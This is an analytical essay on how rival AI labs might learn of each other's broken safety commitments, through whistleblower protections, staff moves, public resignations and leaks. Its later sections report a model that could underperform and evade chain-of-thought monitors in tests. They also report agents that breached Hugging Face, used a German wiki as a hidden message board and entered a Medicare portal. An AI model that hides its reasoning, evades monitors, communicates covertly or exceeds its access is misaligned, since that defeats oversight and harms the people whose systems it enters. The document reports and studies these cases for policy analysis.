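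The fourth request caused the most disagreement. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, replied that it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, and that disclosures from frontier labs could be dangerous even if well intended. He described an unwritten bargain in which lab leaders let employees voice worries about AI in public as long as they didn't share confidential information. He said that if safety staff broke it, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. Achiam thought a narrower letter about discussing risks without sharing confidential material would have been enough.

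The letter accepts that employees should avoid revealing more than necessary and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should try that first. Saunders and Ziegler explained that the aim was to get companies to create such a process and make sure people used it, thezvi reports. Companies would have little reason to create one if they faced no consequences for not having it.

Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal illustrates Hilton's warning that employees had nobody outside the company to turn to. He says that he sent the board a memo about OpenAI's weak security, received an official warning for it, and later heard that the memo was why OpenAI had fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information. His account is only one side of the story, but anyone at OpenAI who believed it would have hesitated to write to the board.

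Achiam still has a point, because the letter doesn't say who decides whether a process has failed, and in practice it would be the employee. thezvi supported the first three requests but thought that the fourth went too far and that someone facing a serious enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with Achiam that safety staff would be shut out. She wrote that colleagues had actively sought her views on launches, knowing that she might delay them. Her experience may not apply to a secret breach, since managers planning one would have good reason to exclude someone like her.

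The narrower letter that Achiam preferred would have done little to expose a secret breach. An employee who knew of a forbidden training run could have discussed the risks of such runs in general but not revealed that this one existed. Even reports made under the second request would not necessarily reach a rival lab. Only the fourth request would protect an employee who disclosed the run publicly.

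### The complaint to the SEC

Some of OpenAI's contracts may also have restricted reports to the government. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made public their 1 July letter to the SEC's chair. The letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to give up the financial rewards that federal law offers whistleblowers. It also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

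If the allegation about consent is true, employees would have needed OpenAI's consent before reporting the company. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make it tell all past and current employees that they could report violations confidentially. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

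Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint and asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since the start of 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it (Grassley, 2024). The answer would have given some idea of how well the rule deterred employees, though it would not have shown how many never asked. Five other senators also wrote to Altman. The whistleblowers' lawyer said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but AIWI found no publicly disclosed action against OpenAI as a result.

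### What an insider still cannot say

An engineer who has just left a lab that promised to pause might know that a large training run is still going on. Under OpenAI's old exit agreement, she could not have called the lab's managers reckless. She can now, but her duty of confidentiality still forbids her to tell anyone that the run exists.

| Term | What OpenAI did about it in 2024 | Would it stop her revealing the run? |
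|---|---|---|
| Ban on criticism | Dropped it from standard exit papers and released most signers | It added a penalty, but confidentiality already forbade the disclosure |
| Loss of vested equity for refusing to sign | Promised never to do this | Only indirectly, by pushing her to accept the ban on criticism |
| Loss of vested equity after dismissal for a breach of confidentiality | Withdrew the clause, according to Hilton | It would have been a strong deterrent while she was still employed |
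| Company control over share sales | Kept it | Possibly, if she fears that OpenAI would shut her out |
| Confidentiality | Kept it | Yes |

Barnes listed confidentiality agreements first among the things that hold back safety-related criticism of labs. She pointed out that a non-disparagement clause makes a difference only when the criticism rests on public information, because confidentiality covers everything else. Her second factor was labs' informal power to stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners. She didn't remember worrying about money, and thought she had complied with the agreement mainly so that labs would keep trusting her with confidential information, a motive that OpenAI's 2024 promises didn't address.

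Lifting the ban on criticism made former employees more vocal. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit and accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots, Fortune (2025) reported. A rival can learn something from such criticism, especially if several people leave a lab at once and all say they have lost confidence in it, but the rival couldn't tell whether a particular training run had stopped.

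Some insiders disclose facts anyway. Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had skipped the safety board's approval in India was presumably confidential, and there is no public sign that OpenAI sued him. Barnes thought it would be totally against the company's interests to sue over reasonable safety criticism. A lab caught breaking a pause might decide that suing is in its interest, because a lawsuit could discourage the next person from confirming the story.

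By early 2026 the labs differed widely in what they had promised. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that neither confidentiality nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent safety-related whistleblowing, according to AIWI. OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. Their contracts may be no worse than the others', but an employee there has no public commitment to rely on. Even Anthropic's statement is limited to whistleblowing, which doesn't clearly include telling a competitor. Some statutes also override confidentiality for certain reports to authorities, but not for reports to a rival lab.

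Equity can also keep people cautious without any threat. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just founded a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing" about his vested but locked-up OpenAI equity, which made up a huge share of his net worth. He did not say OpenAI had threatened him, but someone in his position has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the company.

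To avoid some of these problems, Barnes supported an idea she credited to Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A lab would mark certain public statements as "underlined", and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions that would appear publicly beside them. She thought a promise to pause at a given level of capability would be an excellent candidate. A rival could then check the promise for objections without asking anyone to break a contract. The rival would still have to trust the lab not to delete objections, so someone outside the lab would probably need to run the system. An arrangement like this, agreed in advance, would be a simple kind of formal verification.

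## Researchers who change labs or resign in public

Researchers who leave a lab still owe it confidentiality, but they remember what it was working on. Many go straight to a competitor, so job moves are the most obvious way for one lab to find out that another has broken a safety commitment. What they tell their new colleagues mostly stays private. Others resign and explain why in public, as several did in 2026. The most outspoken of them accused the labs of recklessness, but not of secretly breaking a particular promise.

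### Who moves where

Nolan's 2025 article on engineers leaving OpenAI and DeepMind cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire. Among people hired at least two years earlier, 80% had stayed for two years at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

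These figures give a rough idea of how fast news of a breach could travel. If people left OpenAI at a steady rate, a two-year retention of 67% would mean nearly 10% left in any six months. At Anthropic, about 5% would. So if 20 people knew about a secret breach, one or two of them would leave within half a year, though not necessarily for a rival. The lab could also pay those 20 people to stay.

The imbalance in these moves matters at least as much as the totals. Anthropic hires many people who know how OpenAI and DeepMind work, but few move the other way. If the three labs agreed to a pause, Anthropic would have a decent chance of hearing about a rival's breach from new hires, while its rivals would be much less likely to hear about a breach at Anthropic. Each lab would need to be reasonably sure that the others were complying, so this imbalance could deter OpenAI from signing even if Anthropic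 felt well informed.

SignalFire's figures predate the summer of 2025, when Meta set up a superintelligence group and staffed it largely by hiring from rivals. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that bidding that year pushed pay packages for top researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became Meta's chief scientist. The hires probably left Meta much better informed about its competitors, at least for a few months.

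More recent evidence consists of individual moves, which show that people still cross between labs but not how often:

- John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, counted him among several recent defectors.
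- Andrej Karpathy, once of OpenAI, joined Anthropic, while Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, went from Anthropic to OpenAI, as The Algorithmic Bridge noted.
- At Elon Musk's company xAI, two co-founders quit within 24 hours in February 2026. That left only half of the founders, and at least five other employees announced their departures within about a week, CNN reported.

### What someone who changes labs can tell

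Researchers who change labs take know-how with them, such as which training methods work and which were expensive failures. New employers are usually paying for this know-how. These researchers also know which projects the old lab had under way and how its staff treated safety rules in practice, which a rival would want to know during a pause.

A researcher who changes labs knows what the old lab did only up to her last day, or earlier if managers cut off her access once they heard about the move. An engineer who leaves in March can't know first-hand whether the lab honoured a pause that began in April. Former colleagues might tell her, but then they become the informants and take the risk. If she tells her new team that she never saw a forbidden training run, the old lab may have kept its promise, or it may have started breaking it after she left.

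She might also have taken part in the breach. Reporting it would then mean telling new colleagues that she had knowingly helped to break a safety commitment, and it could expose old friends to an investigation. Someone who had objected at the time would have less to be ashamed of, but managers would try to keep likely objectors off a secret project. The best-informed people are therefore likely to be among the least willing to talk. A rival might find someone on the edge of the project more willing, such as an engineer who kept the chips running and later worked out what they were for.

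### Non-competes and trade-secret suits

California law voids almost all non-compete clauses, so an engineer can leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic the next Monday with knowledge that is three days old. British courts enforce these clauses if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. Anything they know about a breach would reach a rival up to a year late. If Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months between a new capability and its announcement is right, the lab that broke the pause might already have released the resulting model by then.

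California doesn't enforce employees' non-compete clauses, but employers there can still sue over trade secrets, and a court order in such a case can temporarily have much the same effect. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer in federal court, alleging that he had sold about $7 million of xAI stock, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files about the chatbot Grok. A judge soon temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

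In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to obtain source code and data-centre methods. OpenAI denied this. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described what its departing employees allegedly took but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to take anything or used what they took.

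Both suits were about files, code and technical methods. It's less clear what would happen to an engineer who only told a new colleague that her old lab had never stopped training. A hidden training run could plausibly count as a trade secret, since the secrecy is very valuable to the lab when rivals who knew about the run would restart their own work. The engineer's lawyer could reply that this value comes from deceiving the other signatories rather than from any invention, and a judge might have some sympathy. Even if that argument succeeded, she would probably have broken her confidentiality clause.

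The new employer might face less legal risk, since Judge Lin's reasoning suggests that hiring someone who knows a secret isn't enough to make a company liable. But the warning is useful only if the new employer acts on it, perhaps by confronting the other lab or resuming its own training, and the other lab could then argue that the new employer had used the secret. So the new employer's lawyers would probably prefer that the researcher not share the warning at all.

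But a lab that sued over such a disclosure would have to admit in court that the forbidden run existed. That would be a strong reason not to sue while the breach was still hidden from everyone else. Once the news was out, the lab would have less to lose and might sue to deter other employees. Labs negotiating a pause could remove much of this risk by promising not to sue anyone who told another signatory about a breach.

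### What people said when they resigned in 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week in February, but only one raised a specific objection to her employer's conduct. Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI, criticised its emerging advertising strategy in a New York Times essay announcing her resignation. She argued that ChatGPT's users had confided their medical fears and relationship problems because they thought the program had no ulterior motive. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values. He didn't say why he was leaving or what Anthropic had done. The company told CNN that it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

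On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, though he didn't call it fake. According to Coxon, researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

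Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Axios (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Axios called him a whistleblower, and he did warn of a danger, but he told its reporters that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip oversight steps. He also called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026).

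Coxon's praise may have been more informative to a rival lab than his warning. He was angry enough at the industry to leave it and had given up his Anthropic equity, so he had little reason to flatter the company. If he had left during a pause and said that Anthropic was keeping to it, the other signatories could have taken some comfort. But they would still have had to ask how much a researcher sees in four months and whether managers would have told him about a secret run.

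Several Anthropic employees backed Coxon while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher there, echoed Coxon's account. Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

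Lichtenberg described Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but Benton had left about two weeks before he published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) on 11 September, and was about to join the evaluator METR. Josh Engels of Google DeepMind was also moving into independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

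Benton had just spent time on the inside and did not think that secrets were bound to come out. He called the frontier "invisible to everyone outside the companies". He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems or go through an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve themselves), and the public might never know. He wanted companies to disclose how fast capabilities were growing, report safety incidents and near-misses, and submit to independent assessments. He may have been thinking more of the public than of rival labs, which hear more. Still, he would have had less reason to ask for these measures if he had believed that leaks and employees who changed labs would expose any serious breach.

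David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company's culture was broken. He wrote that OpenAI released products, looked for problems and then improved its guardrails. He said this approach guaranteed periodic failures, which were getting bigger as the systems became more capable.

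Robinson thought that AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. He had never met an OpenAI colleague who had experience making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down, according to essay passages in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He considered staying to fight for changes, but he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to think about big ones. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come partly from outside. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and wrote that the decision to speak was his alone.

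OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. During a pause, rivals would badly want an insider to confirm that kind of statement. The passages that Bot Mutiny reproduces don't contradict Pusateri's statement, and Robinson doesn't allege in them that any of his 12 reports was false. This supports OpenAI less strongly than Coxon's explicit statement supports Anthropic, because Robinson's duty of confidentiality might have kept him from saying more.

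| Who | What someone could check, at least in principle | General alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hitzig, OpenAI | OpenAI planned to carry advertising in a product that holds users' intimate disclosures | The chatbot may manipulate users in ways nobody understands |
| Sharma, Anthropic | Nothing specific about the company | The world is in peril |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Models recognise when researchers are testing them, and reason about it | The labs are gambling with people's lives |
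| Hubinger, still at Anthropic | The company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10% |
| Benton, Anthropic | Outsiders have no reliable view of how fast capabilities are growing inside the labs | AI could permanently disempower humanity within a few years |
| Robinson, OpenAI | He met no colleague with experience of aviation or nuclear safety | The culture is broken, and failures are growing |

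Some of the checkable statements are important. Hubinger's, for example, would interest any government that assumed Anthropic had a plan. But none describes a broken safety commitment, and a rival could not have used any of them to decide whether to end a pause. Jan Leike's 2024 complaint that his team was short of compute was closer to what a rival would need, because it concerned something OpenAI had promised.

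Leike's specific complaint also drew far fewer views than Coxon's post, 6.1 million against more than 100 million within days, by Lichtenberg's count. Sharma's post, the vaguest of the three, had about a million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference, because by September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near them and were ready to hear bad news about AI. He also warns that a claim can spread simply because it is already spreading, whether or not it is true.

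The political reaction to Coxon's post suggests exposure might now hurt a lab more than it hurt OpenAI in 2024. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. If a general warning could prompt this reaction, proof that a lab had secretly broken a pause would presumably prompt a stronger one. Lichtenberg's explanation also means the effect could fade when the public mood changes.

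### What the petition says about the staff

The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" asked for an international effort to prepare for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the signatory list saved on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

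A modest share of staff signed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes estimates based on LinkedIn headcounts that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees and 3.3% of OpenAI's had signed, while Google's signatories equalled 1.9% of Google DeepMind's staff. The headcounts include salespeople and recruiters, and thezvi notes that many more than 4% of the biggest names signed. Five of OpenAI's signatories gave a job in pretraining, and Anthropic's infrastructure lead signed too. People in jobs like these would be well placed to notice that a large training run had not stopped, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that insiders would expose a forbidden run.

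Signing took little courage, though. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. So a signature shows that someone is worried about the pace of AI, but not that they would defy their employer. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse, or may have signed before their company took a position. If so many people prefer to be anonymous when they agree with their bosses, few are likely to accuse their bosses publicly under their own names.

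thezvi also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. It is one of the companies that had published no promise to let staff raise safety concerns despite their contracts. Its employees may be just as worried as everyone else's, but other labs have little evidence of it. In a pause that included xAI, they would have less reason to read silence from its staff as a good sign.

Some signatories said openly that they wanted more than trust. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for more transparency about frontier training and how labs use their models internally, and for international coordination that the parties could verify. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that no one would stop unilaterally. They presumably know how much gossip passes between labs, and they still don't consider it a substitute for verification.

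### Whether worried researchers should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of deep learning, published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer urging researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work inside them was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. People who share this view often add that a respected safety team reassures politicians and recruits while the lab carries on as before. Researchers who left could work at Bengio's own non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it lacked time and people.

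Bengio conceded that people who stay have access to "vastly more information and resources" than the public. For informal verification, that access is the main reason to want them there. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at the big labs worked on safety*, a commenter argued that only employees can blow the whistle on flagrantly reckless behaviour, and that they can also leave a paper trail of internal concerns, which might be valuable later even if it prevents nothing at the time. Former employees can in fact still report what they saw, as Kokotajlo did, but what they know soon goes out of date.

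A wave of resignations on principle could make leaks less likely, because it would remove the employees most likely to speak. Suppose a secret run begins, and eight of the people who know about it are worried enough that each has a 10% chance of telling an outsider within six months. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 57%. If four of the eight had resigned before the run began, and the lab had replaced them with people who would never tell, the chance would be 34%. These numbers are only illustrative, since real people influence one another.

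OpenAI may already have lost some of the people with the contacts and standing to hold it to its safety commitments. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and its former head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, had all left by mid-August 2026. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there, left in July. Even if their successors are just as conscientious, new arrivals have fewer friends in other teams to tell them what is going on, and less standing if they object.

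The effect of a resignation depends heavily on its timing. Someone who quits before a lab breaches a commitment leaves without knowing about the breach, while someone who quits because of it can alert outsiders without disclosing anything confidential, especially if several colleagues resign in the same week. Former employees can also pass on what colleagues have told them, as Kokotajlo did about the Indian test.

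Worried staff who stay may not speak up either. Coxon told Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had more or less accepted that the race was happening and had decided to make their own work as safe as they could. People who think this way might see a broken pause as another sad but predictable event. If the most worried people leave and the rest are resigned to the race, a lab could have hundreds of employees who fear AI but very few who would report a broken pause.

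Researchers have power over their employers because the best of them are hard to replace. Curi reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety if they want to keep top talent. A lab caught breaking a pause might lose the people it needs to profit from its head start, which could deter it more than bad press would. But this threat works only if researchers find out about the breach and enough of those who would quit over it still work there.

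## Two OpenAI secrets of 2026: one leaked, the other found by outsiders

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a subscription technology news site, revealed how OpenAI had built its next model, Astra. Its source was an anonymous insider. Three days later Reuters revealed that OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) had used a German wiki as an unauthorised message board for part of the spring. OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks, but the public learned of it only because two outside researchers had found the messages online.

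OpenAI kept both secrets that summer, and its staff owed it confidentiality in both cases, so comparing them may help explain why some secrets leak and others don't. Neither is a clear case of a company secretly breaking a commitment, because OpenAI had not plainly promised to avoid Astra's design or to announce every incident.

### Chain of thought and recurrent depth

A language model writes its answer in small pieces and can do only a limited amount of computation before each one. Researchers call this limit the model's depth. Even the best models can't solve a complex problem within that limit, so they write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue. These notes are the model's chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares them to the working that people jot down for a hard maths problem, and credits them with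 most of the reasoning advances of the previous two years.

Because the notes are usually in plain English, a person or another AI can read them and look for signs that the model is cheating or deceiving its developers. A model's monitorability is how reliably this works. The notes aren't a complete record of what happens inside a model, but OpenAI said in 2025 that reading them had helped it catch bad behaviour while training a new model.

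Monitorability also affects what insiders can report, because they can't blow the whistle on what a lab's agents did if nobody there can tell what happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators worked out what had happened largely by reading the agents' chains of thought, as Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out to Kahn (2026) in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*.

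An ordinary model passes information through a stack of layers once before it writes the next piece of text. A model with "recurrent depth", or a looped transformer, passes the information through some of those layers more than once. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 layers that runs 40 of them twice does the work of 140 layers. It can do more of its thinking "in its head", as Hashim puts it, so it relies less on written notes.

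This approach is attractive because a smaller, cheaper model can perform as well as a bigger one. The worry is that developers will take it further until models do most of their reasoning in a form people can't read, which researchers call "neuralese".

### What OpenAI's chief scientist had signed

In July 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The paper described readable chains of thought as a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity for safety. It asked developers to study how to keep them readable and to consider readability when deciding how to build models. It also asked developers to evaluate how monitorable their models were and report the results, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

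This was a recommendation by a group of researchers, not a promise by their employers. It set no minimum level of monitorability and didn't rule out any particular design. A lab could follow all of it and still accept some loss of monitorability for a cheaper model, disclosing that decision at launch.

Some people in the field nevertheless treated it as a line no lab should cross. According to Kahn, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Hashim describes a similar view, that a lab should never give up any monitorability for performance, because others will then do the same. A chief scientist's signature gave rivals some reason to expect restraint, but an unwritten expectation is very hard to enforce, and OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had never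 agreed to it.

The request to report results was the easiest to check, and OpenAI met it when it launched Astra. Constantin writes that the request has more force in Europe, because the EU's code of practice for AI developers turns it into a filing to the European Commission's AI Office. But rival labs don't necessarily learn anything from a filing to a regulator.

On balance, Astra's design did not breach a safety commitment, but it is a useful test of informal verification because rivals and safety researchers badly wanted to know about it and OpenAI had not told them.

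### The leak and the launch

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim, summarising the story, says it relied on one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", who identified the technique as recurrent depth.

Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo responded with a string of expletives. Wildeford called the technique "potentially reckless". Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

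Pachocki replied on X by the next day that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim explains that this was reassuring because GPT-4, which came out in 2023, couldn't do much in a single step, so a model with at most twice its depth would still have to write down a lot of its reasoning. But OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had left out the details of the model's architecture, so outsiders couldn't easily check the comparison.

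Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Kahn reports that he and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm. In effect, OpenAI confirmed the leak within about a day. An anonymous claim is more useful to rivals if the company would look foolish denying it, and OpenAI was about to release Astra to people who would study it closely.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI stressed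 that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

The detailed report that came with the model was blunter and described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Pachocki also published an essay, "An Alien Mind", in which he wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", as *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him. (CoT is short for chain of thought.)

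This admission was unusually frank, but the leak probably didn't prompt it. The tests behind the safety overview included a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, which OpenAI could hardly have planned, run and written up in two days. So outsiders would almost certainly have learned on 3 September that Astra was harder to monitor, even without the leak.

A leak can be accurate about what a lab is doing and still leave outsiders confused about how dangerous it is. This one named the technique, which the safety overview doesn't mention, but it may have misled people about why monitorability had fallen. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall to models becoming more intelligent, not to changes in their architecture. Pachocki had written much the same. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, but Raschka, an independent writer on machine learning,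 also questioned whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought.

Reece (2026), in *Astra*, wondered whether OpenAI had leaked the story on purpose, to get awkward news out of the way before the launch. If it had, rivals could learn nothing from the episode about whether insiders leak secrets. The angry reaction of OpenAI's researchers makes a deliberate leak less likely, though Reece allowed that one could have caused an unexpected uproar.

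### What two days' warning was worth

The leak gave critics time to complain and OpenAI time to reply. It probably also produced one useful number, since Pachocki offered his comparison with GPT-4 in response to the story. OpenAI still began releasing the model to selected customers on the expected day, and no rival had any right to stop it.

OpenAI had chosen Astra's architecture long before the leak. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company concluded soon after the Hugging Face attack in July that Astra might reach its highest level of risk for cyberattacks. It then restricted internal use of the model for a while before letting more staff use it for coding. Astra therefore existed at least several weeks before the leak. OpenAI must have chosen the architecture even earlier, because a developer has to settle on one before the main training run begins.

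Suppose the leading labs had agreed not to use recurrent depth. OpenAI would have broken the agreement when it started training Astra, but its rivals would have found out only when it had a finished model ready to sell. If they had then abandoned the agreement too, they would have been months behind. The leak would have met the first two conditions for informal verification (enough people know, and one of them tells) but not the third (the news arrives in time).

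The leak could also have helped rivals imitate the breach. A journalist can expose a forbidden training run by reporting only that it exists, but has to describe a forbidden technique to expose it. Once The Information named recurrent depth, any lab unsure about the technique knew that OpenAI thought it good enough for its best model. The experts who feared that the technique would become normal therefore had reason to worry about the leak as well as the model's launch.

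OpenAI has since made what looks like a promise about monitorability, writing in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". But Gizmodo noted that OpenAI didn't explain how it might define the limit. This is even vaguer than the 20% compute pledge, which at least contained a number. Unless OpenAI sets a limit that its staff can see, they won't be able to tell when the company has passed it.

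### How the public learned about the agents

OpenAI's agents acted against outside systems in several cases between May and September 2026. Three of these cases show the different ways such incidents can become public.

According to Fortune (2026), the main part of the attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to disclose it, on 16 July, but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack. It announced this within days.

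Insiders later supplied more details. A letter to OpenAI from a group of states, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites a Reuters article of 24 July in which sources said that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. On 5 August, two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference that the breach had its origins on 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI revealed this earlier part of the story voluntarily, 90 days after it happened.

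The agents were active on DseWiki, the German wiki for programmers, for about two months from mid-May. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a connection with OpenAI. Von Arx and Byrd gave their report to Reuters, which published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on 4 September.

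The public learned of the Australian case from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who described it in a speech at the United Nations. On 18 June an OpenAI research model had entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 13 days before the speech. Albanese said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached individual records.

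| Case | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned, and from whom | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Main attack 8 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack, from Hugging Face; by 24 July for OpenAI's role, from OpenAI | 8 days for the attack; at most 16 days for OpenAI's role |
| German wiki | From mid-May, for about two months | Some weeks before 4 September; OpenAI has not given a date | 4 September, from outside researchers through Reuters | About 16 weeks |
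| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September at the latest | 23 September, from the prime minister | 14 weeks |

No insider first made any of these cases public. The delay was shortest when the victim noticed the attack and had every reason to announce it. Services Australia seems not to have known that anything had happened until OpenAI told it.

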